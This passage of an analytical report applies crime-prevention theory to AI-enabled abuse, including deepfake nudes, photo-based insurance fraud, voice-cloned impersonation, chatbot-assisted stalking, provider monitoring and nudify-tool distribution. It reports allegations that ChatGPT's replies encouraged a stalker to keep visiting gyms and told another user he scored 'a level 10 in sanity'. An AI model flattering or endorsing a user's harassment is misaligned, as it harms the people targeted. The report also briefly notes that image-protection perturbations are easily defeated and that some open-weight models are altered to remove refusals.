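Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8 percent with "only 4.7% in prior studies", but give no source for the lower figure. It may come from *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of what was then the largest public site for sexual deepfakes. Han and colleagues found that 95.3 percent of the targets they looked up were women, which leaves 4.7 percent. If that is the origin, the figure describes gender, not fame. Han and colleagues' estimate for people who were far from being celebrities was 14 percent, or 271 of 1,942.

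Even 14 percent is hard to compare with 55.8, because the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Han and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | October and November 2023 | January to March 2026 |
| Site's rule on targets | Celebrities only | No restriction on fame |
| Threshold for a celebrity influencer | Site's rule: 100,000 followers (200,000 on TikTok) | More than 10,000 followers |
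| What they counted | The 1,942 people depicted most often | 24,105 images and videos |
| Not celebrities | 14% | 55.8% |

The site rule probably matters most. MrDeepFakes enforced its rule badly, but a site that presents itself as a place for celebrity fakes will mostly attract celebrity fakes. Hawkins and colleagues searched for the label "Celebrity", so they selected for famous people. Request boards are biased toward less famous people, because fakes of well-known actors already exist in large numbers and people have more reason to ask a stranger for a picture they can't find.

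Other differences between the studies would have hidden part of a shift. Han and colleagues used a stricter threshold for celebrity, so they would have counted some of the influencers whom Cui and colleagues classed as celebrities as ordinary people. They also looked up only the most frequently depicted half of the site's targets, which probably left out many ordinary people, since they tend to be depicted less often.

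The shift is probably real, since fewer photos are now needed, but these two studies cannot show how large it is. A better test would follow one site with unchanged rules over several years. Surveys of possible victims avoid the problem of site rules. In a March 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. Indicator, a publication on online deception, puts that at about a million teenagers, very few of whom can be famous. The survey shows that ordinary teenagers are targets, but it does not show when this began because it gives no earlier figure.

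### Procedures that accept a photo as proof

In the lamp fraud, the suitable target is the shop's refund procedure. Many other procedures also accept a picture as proof. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, lists banks that accept pictures of cheques, employers that repay expenses from pictures of receipts, and insurers that pay for damage they have seen only in a photo. These procedures were reasonably safe as long as faking the picture took more effort than the money was worth.

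A fraudulent insurance claim can start from a real accident. A driver scrapes a door, photographs it, and uses an image generator to turn the scrape into a crushed panel. The insurer pays for a new door, and the driver touches up the paint and keeps the difference. Because only the size of the damage is false, and the car, policy and date are genuine, the claim is harder to catch than an invented crash, where an investigator can look for witnesses.

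Insurers count the fraud they detect, but their counts are weak evidence about the use of AI. The Association of British Insurers reported 98,400 fraudulent claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024, or about £11,800 a claim, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in 2025 the value rose 14 percent to £1.34 billion while the number of fraudulent claims fell. If generated photos had led to many small new frauds, the number should have risen. But the counts include only the frauds that insurers caught, so they would leave out claims backed by good fakes.

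The insurer Aviva (2026) found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million across its brands in 2025. It reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, especially for cars, but gives no count. In its main British business, home insurance fraud rose 15 percent, and often involved customers exaggerating a genuine loss. Aviva also saw fraudsters shift from staged collisions, which usually take several people, towards inflated claims for damage and injury. This shift is consistent with a growing role for individuals, although Aviva also blames professionals who get involved in claims and push up the costs.

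Vendors' figures are more dramatic. Verisk, which sells fraud-detection services to insurers, surveyed consumers in the winter of 2025–26. In that survey, 55 percent of Generation Z, 49 percent of millennials and 12 percent of baby boomers said they were at least somewhat likely to bend the rules by slightly altering a photo or document for a claim. Verisk profits from insurers' worries about fraud, and respondents risked nothing by answering a hypothetical question. Still, the idea that many people will cheat a little has older support. Felson and Clarke recount American experiments from the 1920s in which researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation.

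### The man who borrowed a streamer's voice

On 24 November 2026, the federal prosecutor's office in Miami announced a 47-month prison sentence for a Florida man who had impersonated the online streamer N3ON. According to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), his victims were the organisers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value depends mainly on publicity. He set up accounts that appeared to belong to N3ON and wrote to the organisers as both the streamer and his representative. He signed agreements in N3ON's name, then sent an AI-generated voice recording to confirm the deal. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency to him. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft.

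The streamer's fame made him useful to the offender, but the target was the organisers' procedure for checking endorsements. They accepted accounts, signatures and a voice that all came from the same person. A streamer's voice is also easy to obtain because hours of it are online.

AI was used for only one step of this fraud, and the department's account doesn't show whether the organisers would have paid without the recording. Impersonation scams worked before voice cloning. A court in Maryland sentenced a New York man to 15 months for impersonating popular crypto influencers, which the US Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to Prison for Impersonating Crypto Influencers* presents as ordinary wire fraud. The Florida man is also a borderline low-resource offender. He seems to have worked alone, but he used several aliases and knew how to convert the cryptocurrency to dollars while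 hiding its source.

### Hiding photos

Somebody worried about image abuse can make their accounts private and take old photos down. This reduces visibility and access, and may well help against a stranger who browses public profiles.

Hiding photos helps much less than it did when offenders needed many of them. Suppose a student has 40 clear photos online and hides 36. That stops an offender who needs 20 photos, but one who needs a single photo still has four to choose from. The student would have to hide every photo, including those on the school's website, in the football club's team picture and on friends' phones. A classmate can also take a new photo, so hiding photos works worst against acquaintances, who already have access to the student.

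Keeping photos offline is also hard for teenagers, who conduct a good part of their friendships through pictures, and for people such as musicians and estate agents, who need their faces online to earn a living.

### Altering photos so that AI edits them badly

Another idea is to leave the photo up but add changes too faint for people to notice, which disrupt an AI model that tries to edit it. Hadi Salman and colleagues at MIT described a tool of this kind, PhotoGuard, in 2023. Image generators first convert a photo into a compact set of numbers with a component called an encoder. In its simpler version, the tool looks for a faint pattern, δ, that makes the encoder confuse the photo, *x*, with something else, such as a plain grey square:

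minimise ‖*E*(*x* + δ) − *z*‖², with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here *E* is the encoder, *z* is its output for the grey square, and ε is a limit small enough to keep the pattern invisible. If this works, the generator edits the photo as though it were grey, and the result no longer resembles the person. The tool restores some of the photo's inertia, one of the four properties.

The protective pattern is designed for a particular encoder, so it may not work against a different model or a later version of the same one. A platform can also weaken it by accident when it compresses an upload. Salman and colleagues recognized the problem with future models and suggested that the companies developing image generators should supply the protection and keep it working. In 2024, Robert Hönig and colleagues tested similar tools that artists use against style-copying and found that people could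 defeat them with little effort.

Most low-resource individual offenders wouldn't know how to defeat the protection themselves, but the operator of a nudify tool could build the countermeasure in once for every customer. Photos already in circulation also stay unprotected, and an offender needs only one. Recommending the technique to individuals would therefore overstate how well it can protect them. It may suit a newspaper or a school that publishes many portraits from one place and can process them all again when the models change.

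### Redesigning the procedure

A company that pays out based on a photo can change what it asks for. Debevoise suggests that insurers require several photos from different angles and distances, with an object of known size in the frame. This restores some of the material requirement that AI removed, though image generators are getting better at keeping a scene consistent between views. A live video call in which the insurer's adjuster directs the camera is harder to prepare for. Debevoise also lists original documents sent by post and more in-person visits, which avoid relying on a digital image. The memecoin organisers could have asked the streamer to confirm the deal on a channel he already used in public.

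Debevoise offers these as legal and practical advice, without measuring how well they work. There is better evidence from older kinds of crime. In *Target Suitability and the Crime Drop*, Tilley, Farrell and Clarke cite research that identifies better security, which made targets less suitable, as central to the fall in crime in many countries. Steering locks, for example, made the new cars that had them less suitable targets.

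Debevoise's list also includes software that detects generated images, which asks nothing more of the customer but can flag honest claims. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of every 1,000 claims include a generated photo, and that the software catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine claims. It would flag 27 false claims and about 49 honest ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that an investigator at a British claims firm has this concern. Debevoise likewise warns insurers not to overcorrect by delaying or denying legitimate claims. A flag is therefore a better reason to ask for a video call than to refuse payment.

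Checks on refund claims are hardest to justify for cheap goods. If 3 percent of claims for a $40 lamp are false, the shop loses an average of $1.20 per claim, and any check that costs more than that looks like a waste of money. But this calculation assumes that the 3 percent is fixed. Felson and Clarke argue that a shop which makes theft easy causes more of it, both by encouraging more people to steal and by making each thief more efficient. If word gets round that nobody looks at the photos, the rate may rise to 10 percent. The calculation also leaves out the effect on other shops, because faking a refund claim easily at one shop encourages people to try it at others.

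### When advice becomes blame

Critics of target-based prevention object that it makes victims responsible for what offenders do. If a girl's photo is the "suitable target", somebody will ask why she posted it. Famous people face this kind of blame too. *What do you expect?* (Twomey, Foley and colleagues, 2025) analysed public statements by celebrities who had been targets of sexual deepfakes, and its title comes from the kind of response such people get.

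Giving this advice doesn't in itself blame the victim, just as telling someone to lock their bicycle doesn't excuse the thief. A person who is frightened of a former partner may also want to know what reduces the risk. In practice, though, others can easily come to judge people who didn't follow the advice. Advice can also replace action against the offender, as it did for the victims in the Australian interviews who went to the police.

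A teenager who follows the advice to hide her photos gives up part of her social life, and she still isn't protected from a classmate who already has one on his phone. A bicycle lock, by comparison, costs a few dollars and stops many thieves. It would be unfair to blame the teenager for not taking a precaution that probably wouldn't have protected her.

The objection is much weaker when the target is a company's process. An insurer chose to accept photos because that is quicker and cheaper than sending someone to look, and it can change the rule for every claim at once. Asking it to change the rule doesn't restrict anyone's private life, suggest that the insurer deserved to lose the money, or excuse the customer who sends a fake photo. Others also bear part of the insurer's losses, since Aviva says that fraud raises the cost of insurance for everyone.

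Some businesses are closer to the teenager's position than to the insurer's. A person who sells handmade lamps through a large online marketplace may have to accept the marketplace's refund rules, including one that treats a photo as sufficient proof. Telling that seller to be more careful would also be unfair, because only the marketplace can change the procedure.

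## Guardians and handlers: who can interrupt harassment

An insurer can change its claims form to make fraud harder, but a woman whose former partner keeps making fake profiles of her depends much more on other people for her safety. A friend might spot a profile and report it, or the man's brother might find out and tell him to stop. Criminologists call the friend a guardian, because she protects the target, and the brother a handler, because he restrains the offender.

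Marcus Felson added handlers to routine activity theory in 1986, drawing on an older idea that people keep to rules partly because they care what certain others think of them. This gives those others a "handle" on their behaviour. A handler therefore needs to know roughly what the offender is doing and have a relationship with the offender that they don't want to lose. John Eck later added place managers, so that offenders, targets and places each had their own controller. One person can have two of these roles. When a pupil harasses a classmate, a teacher who has both in her class is the pupil's handler and the classmate's guardian.

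Harassment is a good test of these ideas because the offender and the target often know each other. They may share friends, an employer or a school, so more people can notice and object than when a stranger sends a shop a fake photo.

### Being there, noticing and acting

In Cohen and Felson's theory, a guardian must be capable, which takes more than being present. In a study of residential streets in The Hague, published in 2009, the criminologist Danielle Reynald rated homes by whether anyone was in, whether the occupants watched the street, and whether they stepped in when something looked wrong. Crime was lower at each higher rating.

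The same steps apply online. If *a* is the chance that a guardian is around, *n* the chance that they then notice the offence, and *i* the chance that they then intervene, the chance that they interrupt it is

*a* × *n* × *i*.

Suppose a friend of the woman is online on 90 percent of the days when a fake profile is up, has a 20 percent chance of coming across it, and would report it 30 percent of the time. The friend then has about a 5 percent chance of interrupting the harassment. Being online every day would add about half a percentage point, whereas doubling the chance of noticing the profile would double the chance of interrupting the harassment. With ten such friends acting independently, the chance that at least one would interrupt it is 43 percent, though in practice each may assume that another has already reported the profile.

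In 2013, Meghan Hollis, Felson and Brandon Welsh proposed reserving the word "guardian" for people whose presence discourages a crime, whether or not they intend it to. By that definition, software that scans messages isn't a guardian, but the employee who reads its alerts can be. A broader definition suits AI misuse better because software does much of the monitoring, although a scanner protects people only if someone acts on what it finds.

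### Sixteen years of fake profiles

From 2008 until 2024, James Florence of Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed women he knew. He made profiles in their names, posted altered nude pictures of them with their addresses, and encouraged strangers to contact them. He admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025).

From about September 2023, Florence also used chatbots. He built at least three on two platforms and gave them one woman's name, pictures and personal details. If a stranger asked where she lived, a bot could give her real address and invite him over. Florence had impersonated women for 15 years without chatbots, but now he no longer had to answer the strangers himself.

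The U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes a cyberstalker who had worked in IT for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and used that expertise to hide his identity. He was not a low-resource offender, but setting up a chatbot with someone else's name doesn't require such expertise.

Many people noticed parts of the campaign. In 2013 a friend told one woman about a Facebook account with about 20 fake profile photos of her, and a family friend told another about an altered picture. An administrator at a website for former classmates closed a fake account because of its photos. Each of them dealt with a single account or image, while Florence had more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. Twitter refused a request to take down one of those accounts, which was still public in February 2025.

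Florence's anonymity hindered handlers more than guardians, because a friend can report a fake profile without knowing who made it, but nobody can restrain a person they don't suspect. One victim had considered him a close friend for most of their almost 20-year friendship. Federal agents searched his home in September 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

### The principal's voice

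In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police said that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it with AI. The Banner reports that, according to police, he did so because the principal had started an investigation into improper payments by Darien to a coach who was also his roommate.

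The principal was Darien's boss, so he was the obvious handler as well as the target. He had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract, according to charging documents quoted by WMAR. In the theory, a handler's influence restrains the offender, but here the attempt to use it seems to have given Darien his motive. Someone who confronts a harasser alone may also give the harasser a motive to retaliate.

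The few people who first received the recording by email could have kept it from spreading. Police said a teacher passed it to a student, who spread it around the school and on social media. An Instagram account with more than 340,000 followers also carried it. The principal told police from the start that he thought the recording was AI-generated and that Darien was responsible. By then the principal was receiving hateful messages, and the school system had temporarily removed him from the school (Michigan Public, 2024).

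Detectives needed two months of subpoenas to Google and two phone companies to trace the email account to an internet connection registered to Darien's grandmother, according to a press report reposted by the police union branch FOP Lodge 4. Police also alleged that Darien had searched for AI tools on the school's network, GZERO Media reports. Those searches left a trace of the offence before the recording spread, but they were hardly a useful warning, because teachers often look up AI tools.

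Police arrested Darien in April 2024. Newsday reports that he later accepted four months in jail for disrupting school operations, conceding the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt. The arrest came far too late to protect the principal's reputation. The staff who received the email and the officials who responded to it would have had a better chance of protecting it if they had checked where the email came from before passing it on or acting on it. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a school that ignored a genuine recording of this kind would have failed its students.

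### A stalker who changed cities

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from near Pittsburgh, approached women in gyms and then stalked them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) places the offences between May and November 2025. CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer indicted for stalking and harassing 11 women* reports that he moved to another city whenever somebody banned him or reported him to police.

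Gym staff who banned Dadig were capable guardians by Reynald's standard, because they were present, noticed him and acted. But a ban protected only that gym's members and did not alert the next gym. Dadig also talked on his podcast about the women he stalked, so his listeners had evidence that no single gym had. His stalking stopped only when federal prosecutors charged him that November and he stayed in custody.

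According to Court Watch, prosecutors allege that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that its replies encouraged him to continue the podcast despite the "haters" and to visit more gyms. A real friend might have acted as a handler by disapproving or threatening to end the friendship. If the allegation is right, ChatGPT's replies endorsed what he was doing, and he had no friendship with it to lose by continuing.

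According to Edelson PC's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe urged her former boyfriend in July 2025 to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that the chatbot had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

Illness may also limit what any handler can do. Dadig has bipolar disorder, and his lawyer told the court that he had been in hospital three times that autumn, according to TribLive. He continued the harassment even though doctors also had contact with him.

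### The AI provider as guardian

The company that runs a chatbot can interrupt harassment earlier than a gym or school can, because its systems process what the offender types before anyone else is involved. It can have the model refuse, close the account or tell the police.

A model can refuse a request immediately, without an employee having to read it, but it is hard to judge when to refuse if the request looks ordinary. Doe alleges that her former boyfriend had ChatGPT write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports on her, one of which gave him an "integrity score" of 96 percent and her 26 percent, and that he sent such material to her family, friends and managers. Her lawyers point out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited harassment and the scoring of people by their personal traits. But the model had only his account. A woman preparing to leave a violent partner might also ask a chatbot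 to assess his behaviour, and a model that refused all such requests would not help her.

For the other two responses, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag a conversation or account and trained staff then read it in context. The staff dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and users can appeal. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI added a milder response, in which ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence and OpenAI may pause an account after several of them.

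Doe's case shows how a ban can fail. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated the man's account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", rejected his appeal the same day, and restored the account the next day with an apology. On 13 November she wrote to the company, naming him and describing the reports. An employee replied that her message was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January 2026 on charges including bomb threats.

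These are one side's allegations, and Doe has never had access to the chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account by the time of a hearing on 13 April 2026, and a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If Doe's allegations are accurate, the weak step was intervention, the last of Reynald's three, since the company had noticed the man in August and had a report from a named victim in November.

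A police referral worked better for a 21-year-old woman in Florida. Her former boyfriend, a 25-year-old financial analyst, began writing to ChatGPT about their break-up in March 2026 and later described plans to kill her. OpenAI told the FBI. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, says federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threats and insults, and then arrested him. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

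The woman knew about the harassment but could not have known about the plans, and only the provider could have warned of them. The referral was not especially quick, though. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that the man said in a March message that he would kill her by the end of the month. If that date is right, his deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office had the file. His lawyer said he owned no guns, despite what he had told the chatbot.

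Most harassment would never reach the threshold for a referral. A fake dating profile or a humiliating report is rarely an imminent threat of violence, so the likely outcome is a ban at most, and OpenAI does not promise in its policy to warn the person targeted. A ban alone can also leave the danger in place. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its higher threshold for referral. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (정, 2026), by a Korean lawyer, reports that the province sued OpenAI in September 2026, seeking its costs and changes in how the company handles violent conversations.

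American state officials have taken up the same question. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026 over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The Korean column points out that in such cases a company that screens conversations may be held more responsible than one that never looked, which could discourage screening.

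AI companies publish little that would show how well they protect people from lone harassers. Their regular misuse reports mostly describe propaganda campaigns, scam networks and hackers. OpenAI disclosed more than 200 police referrals for July to September 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by type of threat, and no count of arrests. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027 but has not committed to particular statistics. According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic made two referrals within six weeks and has published no threshold for making them.

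### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and that a monitor is 99 percent sensitive, meaning it flags 99 percent of abusive conversations, and 99 percent specific, meaning it leaves 99 percent of innocent ones alone. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged conversation really is abusive is

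(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percent. In a million conversations, 100 are abusive and the monitor catches 99 of them, but it also flags 9,999 innocent ones.

Human reviewers can remove most of the errors. If they are also right 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the monitor's, they confirm 98 of the abusive conversations and wrongly confirm about 100 innocent ones, so about half of the confirmed cases are still mistakes. At five minutes per conversation, the reviewers also spend about 840 hours reading private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

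Looking for repeated flags helps because harassers tend to persist. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is a harasser, every user has 20 conversations, and all of a harasser's conversations are abusive. If staff reviewed only users with at least three flags, about 1 innocent user in 1,000 would reach that threshold by chance, and about 9 percent of the users they reviewed would be harassers. That is nine times the share they would find by judging single conversations. But this calculation treats false alarms as random, when some innocent users trigger them repeatedly. A crime novelist may set off the monitor every day, and so may a woman who keeps telling a chatbot about her husband's threats.

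A victim's report makes a monitor's flag much more reliable. Even if only 1 in 10 such reports were accurate, about 92 percent of the same monitor's flags on the reported accounts would be correct. Doe's message of 13 November was therefore much stronger evidence than another automated flag. It also named the account, so staff could have investigated without searching anyone else's conversations. Providers would still need to check who sent a report, because a stalker could report his former partner's account to get her banned.

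### What monitoring costs other users

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, partly because they believe no person is reading. If they learn that an employee may read a conversation and send it to the police, some will stop writing about violent thoughts. That could include people who would have followed a suggestion to get help.

A woman in Lee County, Florida, faces a felony charge after someone reported her conversation with Anthropic's Claude to police. *Florida Woman Arrested After AI 'Diary' Chat Allegedly Threatened Sheriff's Office* (Hipolito, 2026) puts "diary" in quotation marks. Whether the chat was a diary matters because a threat written in a diary, unlike one a stalker texts to his victim, frightens nobody until someone passes it on, though it may still be evidence of a plan.

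Referrals can also leave out the chatbot's replies. In the Florida stalking case, an officer who read the file found only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's responses. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police held for 54 days after OpenAI reported that he had discussed killing his son. The farmer's lawyer, who denies his client's guilt, also complained that the chatbot's replies were missing. Without them, a user's messages may look very different if he was answering the chatbot's questions or continuing a story it had begun.

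The objection is strongest against having people read conversations after a single automated flag, since in the example above about 99 in 100 of those conversations would be innocent. It is much weaker against refusals, which don't show the conversation to anyone new, and against investigating an account that a victim has named. For harassment, it makes sense to rely mainly on refusals and victim reports, and to reserve wider searches for cases where someone's life is threatened, since even a low chance of being right may then justify the intrusion.

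### Schools and parents

When the offender is a pupil, the school has influence over him and a duty to protect his classmate. School staff, unlike AI companies, also know both children and see them every day. Their ability to use this advantage depends on preparation. In 2025 the Stanford researchers Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu reported, based mainly on interviews, that most schools were not yet talking to pupils about the risks of nudify tools.

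In August 2025, AI-generated nude images of a 13-year-old girl circulated among pupils at a middle school in Louisiana, the Associated Press reported. She and her friends asked a guidance counsellor and the school's sheriff's deputy for help. The adults couldn't find the images because pupils were sharing them on Snapchat, where messages disappear after viewing, and the principal doubted that the images existed. On the bus that afternoon, the girl hit a boy she saw showing one of them to a friend. The school removed her, and the authorities later charged two boys.

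The adults were present, and the girls had told them what was happening. The adults' mistake was to treat a missing picture as a reason for doubt, when the app deletes pictures by design. A school could decide in advance that a pupil's report is enough to separate the children involved, call the parents and ask each pupil who received an image what they saw. None of these steps requires a teacher to find or look at the image, which may well be illegal to possess here.

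Parents usually have more influence over a child than a school does, but they know less about what happens at school. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted them if it deactivates the account over violence. In effect, the company detects the problem and leaves the response to someone the teenager may listen to. The alert wouldn't cover a fake nude made with another company's app, and it works only if a parent has linked the accounts. Parental controls in app stores may cover more tools.

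Adults who harass people rarely have a handler who could interrupt them. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. This might help a man in a crisis who had named his sister while he was well, but a man who enjoys frightening his former partner is unlikely to sign up.

### A model on a home computer

When an offender runs an open-weight model at home, no company receives his conversations, so even perfectly accurate monitoring by providers could not lead to a ban or a police referral. He can also choose a version that someone else has altered to remove its refusals.

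An offender may still reveal what he is doing to people nearby. Some of the men in the Australian interviews showed their deepfakes to friends to impress them. These friends could have acted as what Felson calls handlers, because they knew about the deepfakes and the men cared about their opinion. An objection from one of them would have taken little effort and removed part of the reward.

If the offender tells nobody, the first people who can act are those who receive what he made. They can decline to forward it, tell the person it depicts or describes, and save any messages and the sender's details. The woman in Florida had kept screenshots, so when the police came to her door she could show them what the harasser had been sending.

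## App stores, search engines, payment firms and hosts as place managers

Running an open-weight model at home requires nobody's permission, but a pupil who wants a fake nude of a classmate usually takes an easier route. He searches for a tool, opens a website or installs an app, uploads a photo and perhaps pays a dollar. Different companies run these steps, and several of them could refuse to serve him.

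App stores, search engines, payment firms and hosts are place managers because they run the setting. John Eck used the term for people such as landlords, bar owners and shopkeepers, who look after a place for their own reasons and may prevent crime there in the process.

### What a place is when the setting is a service

The owner of an app store does much the same work as the owner of a bar. Tamara Madensen, who studied bars, sorted a manager's work into organising the space, regulating conduct, controlling access and acquiring resources. Apple arranges the search results in its store, writes rules for apps, decides which developers to admit, and takes a commission on sales. A service can reasonably count as a place if somebody can do these things there.

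One attempt to make a fake nude can pass through several such places. A search engine runs the results page, and an operator runs the nudify site. But the operator rents servers from a hosting company and a web address from a registrar, and may need a payment firm to collect money.

The place manager closest to the offence is usually the least helpful in preventing it. The operator of a nudify site makes money from the offence, whereas a bar owner has a business reason to prevent fights because they drive customers away. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, criticise US government guidance for assuming that the image generator is trustworthy and only the user is malicious. The guidance recommends measures such as blocking certain prompts, which do nothing on a site that needs only a photo and is designed to produce a nude image of the person in it. Prevention then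 depends on companies further from the offence, such as app stores and payment firms, for which nudify tools are a very small part of the business.

### Who gives managers a reason to act

In 2010, Rana Sampson, Eck and Jessica Dunham asked why managers, guardians and handlers so often fail to act when they could. They answered that these people also respond to incentives, and called whoever supplies the incentives *super controllers*. For example, a licensing board can reduce fights in a bar indirectly, because its power to close the bar gives the owner a reason to hire door staff. Regulators, courts, business partners, customers, the news media and a manager's own family can all be super controllers.

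A manager who cares only about money will act if

*p* × *L* > *c* + *v*

where *p* is the chance that doing nothing brings a penalty, *L* is the size of the penalty, *c* is the cost of checking, and *v* is the revenue that the manager gives up. Suppose that checks would cost an app store $10 million a year and that removing abusive apps would lose it $20 million in commission. A 5 percent chance of a $500 million penalty is worth $25 million, so the store does nothing. At 7 percent it is worth $35 million, and the store acts.

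Super controllers can change either side of this inequality. A court raises *p* or *L*. A journalist who publishes a list of abusive apps also lowers *c*, because the journalist has already done some of the checking.

### How people reach 181 websites

*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) funded by the UK AI Security Institute, traced the supply of nudify tools. In March 2026, ISD researchers found 181 websites where a visitor could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. They did not try the tools, because that could have helped train them and would often have meant paying the operators.

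The sites together drew about 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest drew more than 9 million. These are estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic. If the total adds up the figures for each site, someone who tried five sites is counted five times. But it leaves out 21 of the sites, for which ISD had no traffic data, and any sites that don't turn up in ordinary searches or public posts.

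Most of the sites give away a few images and then sell credits or subscriptions. Some charge as little as $1 an image, and large bundles cost less per image. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could reach on 1 April 2026, two verified that visitors were adults, 61 asked visitors to click a button confirming it, and 100 did not ask about age. A fourteen-year-old with no money could therefore get into nearly all of them, and could probably make an image on many.

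ISD then examined how people had arrived at the ten busiest sites, which received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026.

| Route to the site | Visits | Share | Who could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as a typed address or bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Hosts and registrars |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Publishers of those websites |
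| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social platforms |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

If search engines removed every link to these ten sites, they would cut visits by at most 25 percent at first. If half of the people they turned away found another route, the cut would be 12.5 percent.

The effect could grow over time, because people have to learn about a site before they can type its address. If direct visitors first found the sites by the other routes, in the same proportions as everyone else, then search engines would have introduced about 53 percent of all visitors (40.3 million of the 76.5 million visits that were not direct). That assumption is shaky, since many people presumably hear about a site from a friend or in a private chat. But regular users probably make up much of the direct traffic, while a pupil acting on a whim is more likely to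 start with a search. Search engines may therefore have more influence over first offences, and less over habits, than their 25 percent share of visits suggests.

Search engines also affect some of the links on other websites. When ISD ran simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, the first page of results included nudify tools, and articles recommending them ranked near the top. Some of these articles were on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. ISD also asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. Google and Microsoft thus returned nudify tools through their search engines but refused much the same request through their chatbots.

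A search engine could remove the tools and the articles that promote them from its results, and rank news and advice for victims first. It can't simply refuse these searches, as the chatbots do, because parents, journalists and victims use the same search terms as offenders.

Social platforms and advertising networks supplied far fewer visits, although YouTube and X alone sent more than 3 million. Their rules prohibit much of this promotion. Meta also prohibits it in ads, yet ISD found that advertisers posted identical ads for nudify tools more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Ads should be among the easier forms of promotion to stop, because the platform has a paying customer and a copy of the ad.

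### What the app stores let through

ISD also searched Apple's and Google's app stores with words that sellers commonly use for nudify apps. It found numerous apps in March 2026 and none in June, and concluded that both stores had acted against apps that advertise themselves this way.

In *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American advocacy group, tested what apps could do as well as how they were described. TTP set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and switched on parental controls for one account in each pair. On every account, the researchers tried 14 search terms, then downloaded and tested the first 15 apps from each search. They tested the apps on AI-generated photos of women who don't exist.

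Both stores blocked the most explicit terms, which fits what ISD saw in June. But searches for ordinary kinds of photo and video editing still led to apps that could undress the woman in the picture or put her into a sexual video. TTP counted 135 such apps across the four accounts. Both companies also showed the accounts advertisements for nudify apps.

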